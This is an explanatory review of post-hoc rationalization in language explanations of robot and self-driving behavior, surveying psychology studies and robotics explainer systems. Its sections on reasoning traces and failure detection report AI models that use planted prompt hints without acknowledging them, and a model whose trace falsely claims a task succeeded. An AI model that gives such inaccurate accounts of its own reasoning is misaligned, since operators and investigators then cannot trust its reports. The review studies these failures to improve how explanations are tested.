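# Post-hoc rationalization in language explanations of robot behavior and failures

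## How a report of a cause differs from a reconstruction

Post-hoc rationalization means working out reasons for an action afterwards and presenting them as the actor's own. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, and it now matters in robotics because many robots and self-driving cars come with a language model that answers questions about the machine's behavior, such as why the car braked or why the delivery robot is standing still in a corridor. Operators read these answers when they decide whether to step in, and investigators may read them after an accident. An answer can carry information about what caused the behavior, but an identically worded answer can be a plausible reconstruction based on a video, a log or general knowledge about robots.

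A robot's *policy* is the program or neural network that turns its observations (camera images, distance readings) into actions (steer, grip, stop). Engineers can write a policy by hand, but many policies are learned from examples. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes driving policies that learn from pairs of observations and human driving actions. Such training rewards the right action and doesn't require a reason for it. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy built on a model of images and text. It outputs robot actions and sometimes text.

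The *explainer* is the system that writes the explanation. It may be the policy itself, as when an operator questions a VLA that can output text, or a separate language model whose only link to the policy is a set of stored files. The *record* is the stored video, sensor readings, actions and logs that an explainer or investigator can read. It seldom includes all the intermediate values that a neural policy computes between image and action, so it often lacks the step that matters most for explaining why the robot acted as it did. Some models also write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is text that comes before the action or answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models used hints planted in their prompts but acknowledged them in only a minority of their traces, so a trace may not be better evidence than a later explanation, even though it comes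 first.

### A robot at a glass door

In an invented example, a delivery robot drives up to a glass door in an office building and stops because its policy mistakes a reflection in the glass for an obstacle. A person happens to be walking past, but the robot would have stopped in an empty corridor too. When a supervisor asks why it stopped, the explainer answers, "I stopped to let the person through."

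"Why did it do that?" can be a question about three different causes here. The supervisor may want to know what event set off the stop, which was light reflecting off the glass. An engineer is more likely to want the input that the policy responded to, a patch of the camera image that it treated as something solid. Someone deciding whether to take the whole fleet out of service wants the training or design fault behind that response. For example, the engineers might have trained the policy on recordings with hardly any glass doors. All three answers are correct, but an account that gives one of them to a person who needed another can still mislead.

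*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar chain for a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris covers the camera, the software misreads a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, the car drives at 50, and a bump that no sensor could detect sends it off the road. The debris contributed to the crash by changing how the software represented the world, while the bump contributed without changing that representation. A listener who hears only part of such a chain tends to guess the rest, and the guess can be wrong. In another of the paper's examples, an image classifier labels a cat a carnivore, and the explanation mentions whiskers. The cat in the picture has whiskers, so the reader assumes that the classifier detected them, when it may have mistaken blades of long grass in the background for whiskers. The person at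 the glass door is like the cat's real whiskers, because anyone who checks the video will find the person there and will probably stop checking.

Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish explanation ("why did this behavior manifest?") from justification ("why is this behavior correct?"). The doorway answer is a good justification because a robot should let people through. That accounts for much of the answer's appeal, but it isn't evidence of what caused the behavior.

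### Report, reconstruction, rationalization

An account is a *report* if its content depends on the process that produced the behavior, so that a different cause would have led to a different account. A *reconstruction* is an account that a person or system infers from other evidence, such as video of the behavior or knowledge of what robots usually do at doors. A *rationalization* is a reconstruction that gives reasons and is presented as the actor's own account. If an explainer has only the video and outputs "the robot probably stopped for the person," it has produced a reconstruction. If it instead outputs "I stopped to let the person through," its reconstruction is also a rationalization.

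A reconstruction can be true, but that does not make it a report. A technician who never saw the robot move might look at the door, notice the glare and guess the cause correctly. Accident investigators routinely work this way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it learned that phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

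Faithfulness, plausibility and truth are also distinct. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what actually determined the action, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Whether it is *true* is a separate question because explanations make claims about the world as well as about the robot. Suppose the explainer had answered, "There was an obstacle in the doorway." That would be faithful, because the policy did stop for what it treated as an obstacle, but false, because the doorway was clear. "A person was walking past" is true but unfaithful as an explanation of the stop.

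Plausible explanations are easier to produce than accurate ones. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model tune the settings of a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and explain why each change should help. The changes improved performance 72% of the time, but the stated mechanism matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In one run, the model predicted that the new settings would reduce cache misses, which are failed lookups in the processor's fast memory. The program got slightly faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. The model's error was about a computer program rather than about itself, but a reader could not have told the correct explanations from the incorrect ones by their wording.

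A false explanation need not be a lie. Psychologists use the word *confabulation* for cases where a person who has no access to the answer gives one anyway instead of admitting ignorance. *Stranger than Fiction* quotes a definition in which the person does this "with no intention to deceive". Chacón Sartori points out that patients who confabulate after brain damage believe their own explanations. A language model can produce the same kind of text without any motive. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, the last of which was reading the poem aloud several times, although it had no means of reading aloud. Comșa and Shanahan attribute this answer to mimicry of the many human accounts of writing in the training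 data.

### What people can tell about their own choices

The best-known evidence that sincere people do this too comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, run in a shop as a supposed consumer survey, 52 passersby chose the best-quality pair from a row of four pairs of nylon stockings and then explained their choice. The pairs were identical, but position had a large effect, and people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part.

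Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by recalling the mental process. For example, people find a stocking's quality a more plausible reason for choosing it than its place on a table. On this account, people are often right, because the real cause is often the obvious one. A study that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows supports this. Participants read a file on a job applicant, rated her, and then stated how much each of several details, such as her academic record or a spilled cup of coffee, had influenced their ratings. For ratings of her intelligence, these statements correlated 0.94 with the details' true effects. Observers who never saw the file and guessed how such details would affect their own ratings reached 0.98. For ratings of how much participants liked her, their statements correlated −0.31 with the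 true effects, and the observers did no better or worse. An accurate explanation can therefore be a reconstruction from common sense, and Nisbett and Wilson proposed a stricter standard that credits people with awareness of a cause only when they are more accurate than an observer who has a general description of the situation.

The main objection to the stocking result is that "quality" may have been the right answer. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, take up an argument that Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller first made in 1978. Shoppers tend to look at the items one at a time from left to right. Suppose each shopper follows the rule "prefer this pair if it is no worse than the last one". If the pairs are identical, the shopper always chooses the rightmost one. Position then affects the choice only by setting the order of inspection, and the shopper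 still decides by comparing quality. Newell and Shanks compare the case to a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related complaint, that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself and then fault people for failing to perceive the causes.

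"Why" is ambiguous here too. It can ask what in the situation tipped the choice, which was position, or what the shopper was weighing, which may have been quality. Nobody asked the shoppers whether they compared the pairs in sequence, so we can't tell whether they were wrong about their own deliberation. But this objection doesn't show that everything they believed or reported was accurate. Newell and Shanks grant that the rule can leave a shopper wrongly believing that one pair is superior, and virtually all the shoppers denied that position had affected their choices, when it had. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that some may have denied it to avoid looking silly.

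The experiment also does not show that people can only ever guess. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers calculated the actual weights from the choices. Stated and actual weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two home studies and at 0.57 for films. Observers who were shown each person's choices and paid for accuracy had correlations that were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The observers had the full record of behavior and the same common sense, so the gap suggests that the choosers drew on something more. Conditions were favorable, since the choices were simple and participants knew from the start that they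 should attend to how they chose. Still, people seem to report sometimes and reconstruct at other times, and the wording of an answer does not reveal which. With a robot, it is at least possible to check by inspecting its internal workings.

### Two tests

The *cited-cause test* checks whether the cause given in an explanation was needed for the behavior. In the invented glass-door case, testers remove the person, keep everything else the same, including the reflection, and see whether the robot still stops. It does, so the person was not needed for the stop and the explanation is unfaithful.

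The reflection and the person might each be enough to make the robot stop. Removing only the person would then change nothing, even though the policy was responding to both, so testers have to remove each separately and both together. If the robot had driven on once the person was gone, that would show that the person mattered, but not that the robot stopped *to let the person through*, because a policy that halts for any large moving shape would behave the same way.

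The *source test* examines where the words came from. It keeps the record the same, changes the true cause and asks whether the account changes. Engineers could, for instance, swap in a second policy that ignores reflections but stops for people, and feed it the identical camera stream. The stop command comes at the same moment. The video, the sensor readings and the logged action are the same as before, and now the person really is the cause. If the explainer gives the same sentence in both cases, then the sentence did not depend on the cause. (Language models vary their wording at random, so a fair comparison needs many repetitions of each case.)

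When the policy and the explainer are one network, experimenters cannot swap the policy without swapping the explainer, so they have to alter an internal state instead. Lindsey did this with language models by adding a pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activity and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favorable settings. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also relies on an intervention that leaves the visible input unchanged, so the model cannot get the answer from the text.

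Researchers disagree about whether that last condition should count. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, was high or low. In one exchange the model correctly answered that it was low, reasoning that its recent responses had been consistent and focused. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal form of introspection, because a causal chain leads from the setting to the answer. Lindsey excludes such cases, because the chain runs through text that any outsider could read. The source test also excludes them, because it holds the readable text fixed and counts any inference from that text as a reconstruction, however good the inference is. This distinction is useful to an investigator because an account that only restates the log adds no independent evidence.

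The two tests together have four possible results. Only the rows in which the robot still stops fit the doorway story as told. The other rows would require a policy that did respond to the person.

| Person removed | Cause changed, record kept the same | What the account is |
|---|---|---|
| Robot no longer stops | Account changes | A report that names a real cause |
| Robot no longer stops | Account stays the same | A reconstruction that happens to be right |
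| Robot still stops | Account changes | A report that names the wrong cause |
| Robot still stops | Account stays the same | A reconstruction that is wrong |

A reconstruction, whether right or wrong, becomes a rationalization when the explainer presents it as the robot's own reason. Right reconstructions are riskier in daily use because people come to trust the explanations when the obvious cause is the real one. An explanation will read the same when the real cause is something less obvious, such as a reflection.

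An explanation can depend on the real cause of a robot's behavior and still name the wrong one. Suppose the policy's internal obstacle signal reaches the explainer, but the explainer has learned from its training data that obstacles in doorways are nearly always people, so it outputs "person". Had the policy stopped for a low battery, it would have output something else. The explainer receives the right information but mistranslates it, which engineers may be able to repair. One of Lindsey's experiments shows a more serious error. The experimenters put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's answer, and the model afterwards called it an accident. When they also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier internal activity, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account depended on its internal state but was still wrong about where the word came from, so a tester has to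 change the actual cause, not just something inside the network.

Many explainers are separate language models that receive only the record, and these don't need the source test. Apart from random variation, such a model gives the same explanation whenever the record is the same, so its accuracy depends on how much of the cause the record contains. At the glass door, one logged line giving the position of the supposed obstacle might have been enough for a correct explanation.

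## Explainers trained on reasons written by people

An early way to have a machine explain its behavior in words was to record what people say while doing the same task and train a neural network to produce similar sentences. Researchers built such explainers for video games and driving in the late 2010s. General-purpose models of images and text have since taken over much of this work, but some of them learned from the same human-written reasons. The older systems are also simple enough that one can list all the information they use to generate an explanation.

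### Frogger

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, worked with a program that plays *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river on floating logs. They chose the game partly because learning algorithms don't learn to play it the way people do.

Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud and then matched their remarks to particular moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers needed correct answers to score against, so they turned the remarks into a grammar, a set of rules that supplies a suitable sentence for any situation. The rule that applies depends on the board before the move, the move and the board afterwards. The researchers then used the grammar to generate the sentences for training and testing.

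The network that learned from them is an encoder-decoder, a design from machine translation. The encoder compresses the two boards and the move, written as a string of symbols, into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns that list into a sentence, one word at a time. The sentence matched the right grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on how crowded the board was. Always using the most common rule would have matched 17% to 20% of the time.

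A sentence counts as "right" here if a player would probably have said it in that position. Ehsan and colleagues define AI rationalization as explaining behavior as if a human had performed it, and they acknowledge that the result "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process". They accept less accuracy so that explanations are quick to produce and easy to read, and they suggest adding other methods where someone needs a deeper account. The network's input, which they call the program's internal representation, includes the board and the move but not the values the program uses to rank its options. Two programs that make the same move on the same board for different reasons get the same sentence, so the system cannot pass the source test.

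People still liked the rationalizations in a second experiment, in which 53 adults imagined sheltering under a dome while robots fetched their food. They watched three robots do the task identically. One gave rationalizations, one only announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. Participants most often ranked the rationalizing robot first and the numerical robot last. One participant wrote of the rationalizing robot, "He felt like a friend rather than a robot."

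In a follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) dropped the grammar and trained the network on people's own words. Sixty people played a version of the game that paused for ten seconds after each move so they could record a spoken reason for it. Software transcribed the answers, and players could correct them right away and again at the end. This yielded over 2,000 moves with explanations. The researchers now called the output a "rationale", because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses and because they wanted to place the agency with the person who interprets the sentence, not with the program. The sentences still give first-person reasons ("I had to move back so that I do not fall off") that need not be the program's.

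In the first of two user studies, 128 people watched five clips of the frog moving. Each clip came with three rationales: the network's, an excellent human one and one drawn at random from the collection. Participants rated the rationales on four scales, including how well each helped them understand the agent's behavior. The network's rationales scored higher than the random ones on every scale but lower than the excellent human ones. However, human players had made the moves in the clips. The researchers fed those moves to the network and showed participants the result, so the ratings for understanding "the agent" concern moves that no program had chosen.

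The second study, with 65 people, compared two versions of the explainer network. The researchers had found that a learning program can play *Frogger* well from only a small window of the board around the frog. One version received the same seven-by-seven window, and the other received the whole board. Participants preferred the whole-board version by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, and by 46 to 17 for a companion robot that had just made a mistake. One participant expected to use it to "fix a problem within that reasoning". But if the program had played from the small window, the whole-board version could have produced explanations based on cars and logs that the program never received as input, and a repair based on those explanations would be misdirected.

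### An explainer with a link to the controller

Kim and colleagues tried to give their driving explainer access to the driving system's internal state, which the Frogger explainers lacked. They distinguish rationalizations from *introspective* explanations, which draw on a system's internal state and represent how its input caused its behavior. In their view, rationalizations can help people accept a self-driving car but are less useful for understanding what makes it act.

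Their controller is a neural network that takes in dashcam images and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. It divides each image into a grid of 12 by 20 cells and gives each cell $i$ an attention weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights summing to 1. It then computes a weighted sum of the cells' features $x_i$, $y = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, and bases its commands on $y$, its memory of earlier frames, and data such as the car's speed. A cell with a weight near zero can hardly affect the command through the current image, so the weights narrow down where in the image a cause could lie.

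A second network writes the explanation. It receives the controller's two commands and its own weighted sum of the same image features. Kim and colleagues built three versions, which differ in where the weights come from:

- With *strong alignment*, the explainer uses the controller's attention map.
- With *weak alignment*, it computes its own map $\alpha^j$, and training penalizes it for departing from the controller's map $\alpha^c$. The penalty is proportional to $\sum_i \alpha^c_i(\log \alpha^c_i - \log \alpha^j_i)$, which is zero when the maps agree.
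- The rationalizing version computes its own map without any penalty.

In one clip, the controller attended to the vehicle ahead. The aligned versions gave explanations such as "because the car in front is moving slowly". The rationalizing version, whose attention map missed that vehicle, gave the explanation "because it's turning to the right".

The explanation here can report on the controller to some extent, because a shift in the controller's attention could change the sentence even if the video stayed the same. But an attention map shows only where the controller's attention was, not how the controller interpreted that region, so the explainer could still describe the reflection at the glass door as a person. The map can also include regions that made no difference. Kim and colleagues point out that a causal filter from earlier work, which removed about 60% of the highlighted pixels,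 would leave only regions that affect the controller, but they left this for future work.

### Onlookers' reasons as the standard

People who had nothing to do with the controller wrote the explanations used to train the explainer. For their dataset, BDD-X, Kim and colleagues had crowd workers watch dashcam videos of cars with human drivers. The workers imagined they were driving instructors and typed what the driver did and why in separate boxes. They covered 6,984 videos and more than 26,000 actions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons are post-hoc rationalizations, since the workers were not the drivers, and that nobody can currently obtain a human explanation of what the controller was "thinking". They defend the data by arguing that visible evidence, such as a right-turn sign, usually reveals why a driver acted.

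Much of what the workers wrote can be predicted from the action alone. When two workers had described a video's action in identical words, their reasons scored 201 on a measure of similar wording. A reason taken from a different video with the same action still scored 137. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) later found that the BDD-X explanations use a limited set of sentence patterns. An explainer can therefore match many of the workers' reasons by learning which reasons people usually give for stopping, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers matched participants' accounts without seeing the file.

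Kim and colleagues scored their explainers with CIDEr-D, an automatic measure that compares the wording with the workers' sentences and gives more credit for matching distinctive phrases. They also had people judge the explanations for 250 clips, and counted an explanation as correct if at least two of three judges thought it was.

| Version | Match with workers' wording (CIDEr-D) | Judged correct |
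|---|---|---|
| Rationalizing | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Weak alignment | 69.5 | 66.0% |
| Strong alignment | 66.1 | 62.4% |

The judges' percentages correspond to 160, 165 and 156 clips. With samples this small, chance alone shifts a percentage by about three points, so the ratings don't show a clear difference between the three versions. The wording scores differ more, but the two aligned versions in the table also used a controller that concentrated its attention on fewer regions. Without that setting, they scored 64.2 and 62.2, and most of their advantage disappeared.

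Strong alignment ties the explainer most closely to the controller, but the judges rated its explanations lowest. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where there *could* be a stop sign, and that this confuses the explainer. If so, a faithful explanation might describe an empty roadside, and a judge would mark it wrong. The judges could tell whether a reason fitted the scene, but not whether it had influenced the controller. A person drove the car in the video, and the controller's predicted acceleration was off by 2.7 m/s² on average, so an explanation could match the workers' reason for braking in a clip where the controller would not have braked.

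So the design is partly introspective, but the evaluation measured plausibility. Kim and colleagues ran nothing like the cited-cause test or the source test.

### What replaced them

BDD-X was made for one system, but two later models that generate explanations from driving video, *ADAPT* and *DriveGPT4*, also used it, according to *Explanation for Trajectory Planning using Multi-modal Large Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2024). General models can now answer questions about driving without purpose-built training. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) tested Video-LLaMA2, a general model of video and text, with causal and counterfactual questions about driving videos. The model often answered correctly, but it only watched the videos and had no link to whatever was driving.

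The source of the training sentences has also changed. *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists who or what wrote the language in each driving dataset. Crowd workers wrote the reasons in BDD-X. In several later datasets, a language model wrote some of the text, and software generated all the descriptions in CoVLA. Some of the guesses at drivers' reasons therefore now come from machines instead of human onlookers.

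Neither kind of guess is a reliable standard. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows an image from BDD-OIA, a related dataset, in which no traffic light is visible but the human label gives "traffic light is green" as the reason. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes cases in which the model gave the right reason and the human label was wrong. A score that rewards agreement with the label counts the model's correct reasons in those cases as errors.

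Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues recorded 35 experienced drivers in Brisbane explaining 2,050 of their own actions, either in the car just afterwards or later with a video replay. Because these explanations come from the drivers rather than onlookers, they may capture things that only the driver knew. The replay explanations were longer, with a median of 19 words against 13, but a replay also gives drivers more material from which to reconstruct their reasons. A model trained on these data would still learn why a person braked, which may not be why a driving policy brakes.

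### The appeal of goals and beliefs

People readily explain machines in human terms. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people animated traffic scenes and asked them about a blue car's behavior. Three prompts asked for the car's reasons for acting as it did to reach its goal, for what had influenced it, or for changes that would have made it act differently. A fourth asked only for a description, but 38% of those answers contained phrases of purpose such as "waited to" or "in order to".

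Another 382 people rated the explanations, which make up the HEADD dataset. Explanations about goals and explanations about influences both scored higher than those about what could have been different. The best predictor of perceived quality and of trust was how much an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions, regardless of which prompt had produced it. One of the top-rated explanations for a scene with a crosswalk was that the car acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians". Half the writers had been told that the car was self-driving and the other half only that it was a car, but this made no detectable difference to the ratings. Because the scenes were animations, the raters had no driving policy to check a stated goal against.

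People mostly expect human-style explanations even from a robot that looks like a machine, and slightly more so from one that looks human. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people in the UK one of three household robots and asked what explanation they would expect from it for chores such as watering a plant. References to mental capacities made up 64% of the answers for a machine-like robot, 72% for a small humanoid and 74% for one that closely resembles a woman. The correlation with human-like appearance was weak (0.18), and the study was exploratory. It also defined mental capacities broadly, counting "The fridge was empty" as a reference to perception. Kopecka and Such point out that expecting such an explanation is different from preferring it or finding it useful.

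### When an account in human terms is good enough

People get by with explanations of their own behavior that aren't guaranteed to be correct. Jacovi and colleagues use this to defend explanations without that guarantee, counting one as successful if it leaves the listener with a picture of the system that its later behavior does not contradict. Faithfulness helps but isn't strictly necessary. Gyevnar and colleagues add that goals in particular might work as explanations because they still apply when circumstances change. Someone who knows that a car is heading for the station can predict that it will take another street if the usual one is closed, without knowing anything about its software.

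This defence is reasonable for a passenger who wants to know what the car will do next in ordinary traffic. It requires only that the car behave roughly as a driver with that goal would, and a policy that learned by imitating people will often do so, whatever happens inside it. The defence also holds for someone who wants a justification of the action rather than its cause.

An engineer looking for a fault needs more than a reason a person might give. If glare made the robot stop, the explanation "I stopped to let the person through" would lead the engineer to check the software that detects people. Such reasons are also hard to defend in unusual conditions, where a policy may stop behaving like a person. They are least defensible when someone has to assign blame. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could describe a crash in terms of what the car wanted and so draw attention away from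 the people who designed it.

These studies don't show that the explanations work even for the passenger. Ehsan and colleagues measured satisfaction and preference, and Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations that cite goals help anyone predict a vehicle. The standard Jacovi and colleagues propose also depends on how hard the listener looks for contradictions. Nothing would contradict the doorway story until someone saw the robot stop there with nobody around.

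## Failure explanations written from recordings

The Frogger and driving explainers learned what people usually say about an action. That is of little use for fixing a failed robot, because different faults can look the same from outside. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) raised this problem with the rationales of Ehsan and colleagues. When an arm fails to pick up a milk carton, the carton may be out of reach, another object may be hiding it, or the vision software may have failed to separate it from the background. A sentence learned from onlookers can't be used to determine which fault occurred. In the paper's tests, people with no robotics training were best at identifying a fault and its remedy when the explanation covered both what the robot had just done and what in its surroundings had stopped it.

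An explanation like that needs facts about the particular run. Since 2023, several research groups have taken those facts from a recording of the failed run. Software converts the recording into text, and a general language model answers questions about the text. Some newer systems skip the conversion and give the video directly to a model that accepts both images and text.

### From a recording to an answer

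*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) is an early system of this kind. It converts camera images, depth readings, sound and the state of the gripper into text, then asks GPT-4 questions about it. GPT-4 is not fine-tuned on robot failures, so the text has to supply everything specific to the run.

For each camera frame, an object detector labels the objects, and depth readings place them in three dimensions. Fixed rules then determine how the objects relate. For example, one object counts as inside another if the two are nearly touching and more than half of the first object's measured points fall within the second's outer shape. The result is a *scene graph*, a list of objects, their states ("turned off", "filled with water") and their positions relative to one another. The system also cuts the soundtrack into its louder stretches and labels each one with the best match from a preset list,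 such as running water or something dropping.

Most frames repeat the one before, so the system keeps only key events. It selects a frame if the scene graph has changed, a sound has started or stopped, or the robot has just finished a step of its plan, which Liu and colleagues call a subgoal. It records each key event as a line of text with the time, the robot's current action, and the objects and sounds detected.

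The system gives GPT-4 this information in stages. It first goes through the subgoals in order and queries GPT-4 on whether the scene at the end of each one satisfies it, yes or no. At the first "no", it sends the key events up to that moment and prompts GPT-4 for the cause of the failure. If every answer is "yes" but the task still failed, the plan is probably wrong, so the system sends the plan and the final scene instead. In one such case, the robot put a pot on the fourth burner but turned on the second.

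In one example of the whole process, a simulated robot drops a pot while trying to boil water. The robot picks up the pot, puts it in the sink, turns the faucet on and off, and picks up the pot again, and GPT-4 answers "yes" for all five steps. The next step is to put the pot on the fourth burner. The text for the end of that step, at 00:44, lists four burners, all turned off, and an empty gripper. GPT-4 answers "no", and the system sends GPT-4 the earlier lines. They show a full pot in the gripper at 00:34. At 00:36, while the robot is moving toward the stove, the gripper is empty and the sound label is "something drops". GPT-4 answers that the robot dropped the pot at 00:36, so it was no longer holding the pot when it tried to put it down.

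Each part of that answer matches a line of the text. The answer is a good reconstruction because the record includes both the sound of the drop and the empty gripper. It does not explain why the gripper let go, and nothing in the text would have supported an explanation.

### How often the answers were right

Liu and colleagues tested the system on RoboFail, a dataset of 100 simulated and 30 real failures in kitchen and household tasks. For each failure, people compared the system's explanation with the dataset's reference explanation and voted on whether the system's was correct. In an *execution failure*, an action goes wrong, as with the dropped pot. In a *planning failure*, the robot carries out a faulty plan.

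| Version | Execution, simulated | Planning, simulated | Execution, real | Planning, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.4% | 84.2% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Without stepwise questions | 46.5% | 61.4% | 43.8% | 71.4% |
| End of each subgoal only | 76.7% | 71.9% | 56.3% | 71.4% |
| Summary written by a language model | 55.8% | 57.9% | 37.5% | 64.3% |
| Without sound | not tested | not tested | 50.0% | 78.6% |

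The stepwise questions made the largest difference for simulated execution failures. Without them, the share of correct explanations fell from 88.4% to 46.5%, although GPT-4 still received a summary of the run. The wrong explanations often stopped too early. In one run, the version without stepwise questions answered that the robot had no egg to put in the pan. The full system traced the missing egg back to the attempt to pick it up and found that the fridge was closed.

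Another reason the simulated scores are favorable is that the system received the true identity and state of every object in simulation, whereas on the real robot it depended on detectors that make mistakes. The real-robot scores are also based on few cases. The system correctly explained 11 of 16 execution failures and 11 of 14 planning failures, and the apparent benefit of sound comes from three recordings.

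The explanations helped the system repair its plans. The simulated robot recovered from 79.1% of execution failures when the system replanned with an explanation, compared with 41.9% without one. In one case, a cup was blocking the coffee machine. The planner moved the cup first when it had the explanation, but repeated the original steps when it didn't.

A mistaken explanation can instead lead to repairs in the wrong place. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) examined AI agents that revise a robot's program after each failure. The step that needed repair often came well before the robot visibly failed. On a tool-hanging task, an agent that received feedback only on whole attempts kept attributing failures to the final reaching movement and rewriting that part. Its program succeeded in only 7% of the test runs. Feedback on the outcome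 of each meaningful step made it easier to find the step at fault, which is consistent with REFLECT's gain from checking subgoals.

### Narrating the run

REFLECT works on a finished recording. A year after REFLECT, *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RONAR, which produces a narration at each key event. It picks key events by tracking movement in the camera image, movement of the robot's joints and changes of step in the plan. A language model then writes separate summaries of the robot's surroundings, its body and its plan, which RONAR also uses to analyze failures. The plan summary includes the outcomes of earlier steps, so an explanation can connect a failure to something that went wrong several steps before.

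The model writes a narration from these summaries in one of three modes. One includes only what needs the user's attention, another gives a short account in everyday words, and the third adds part names and numbers for debugging. The summary of the robot's body, which Wang and colleagues call "internal", covers joint positions and similar readings but not the computation that selected the action.

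The tests of RONAR covered 70 runs of four household tasks by a one-armed mobile robot, with 76 failures. RONAR's explanations were about 11% more accurate than REFLECT's on the same runs, and about 19% more accurate than those from a version of RONAR given only the camera images. In a study with 24 people, participants who used RONAR's interface found and explained failures much faster than those who watched the raw video. Participants given all the raw sensor data as well as the video were no more accurate than those given the video alone.

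Compressing a run also loses information. Wang and colleagues measured how often their selected key events captured the failure. Apart from keeping every frame, their best setting captured 74% of failures and kept about 250 frames per run. If a failure falls between the selected events, the language model has to infer it from what came before and after.

### Models and benchmarks since 2025

Most newer systems use models that take in video, and many learn from large collections of failures. *RoboFAC* (2025) provides 9,440 recordings of failed attempts, all but 480 of them simulated, with about 78,000 questions and answers. The questions include whether the attempt failed, at what point, why, and how to correct it. *KITE* (2026) uses RoboFAC's benchmark to test a method closer to REFLECT's. The method selects key frames and gives them to an off-the-shelf model along with other evidence. *Diagnose,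 Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) introduced ViFailback, a benchmark of real failures, on the grounds that several earlier robotics benchmarks tested what a robot should do, not what had gone wrong and why.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, trained a model called ARMOR that outputs a verdict (success or failure) and a written explanation, then revises both over several rounds. They tested it on two simulated datasets and two from real warehouses. A language model scored each explanation by how closely its meaning matched a reference text.

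| Dataset | Correct verdicts | Explanation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| RLBench-Fail (simulated) | 91.7% | 0.72 |
| Maniskill-Fail (simulated) | 99.0% | 0.67 |
| Sparrow-Fail (warehouse) | 73.3% | 0.50 |
| ARMBench (warehouse) | 72.5% | 0.70 |

These were the best verdicts in the comparison on every dataset. On RLBench-Fail, the model that ARMOR builds on reached only 37.6% and 0.26 without the extra training. But the gap between simulation and warehouse results is wide, and Qi and colleagues describe the warehouse failures as more varied and subtle. They observed that ARMOR tends to revise its explanation to fit its verdict, because it had more training data for verdicts. In their example, the first explanation was wrong, the next one agreed with the verdict of failure, and a later one was accurate. Agreement between a verdict and its explanation is weak evidence that either is correct,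 because the model learned to make them agree.

Explaining a failure requires recognizing it, which models still do unreliably. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, asking only whether each attempt had succeeded. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. No model exceeded 0.60 on delicate assembly work, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated. Stronger general models released since then may do better.

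Five of the 13 models were specialists, and each scored below the general model it was trained from. RoboFAC's own model shows how a published score can mislead. It labeled all 30 RoboFAC failures in the test as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its published score was 80.6%, but a model that always answered "failure" would have scored 79.7% on the original test set, because about 80% of those recordings were failures.

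Some errors contradicted the recording outright. In one of REFLECT's real clips, an apple falls from the gripper on its way to a bowl, and the bowl stays empty. Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest open model in the test, labeled the attempt a success, and its reasoning trace included the false claim that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. Navasardyan and colleagues found this by reading a small share of the errors without a fixed procedure, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. Gemma's traces were longer on average when it was wrong (1,868 characters) than when it was right (1,464).

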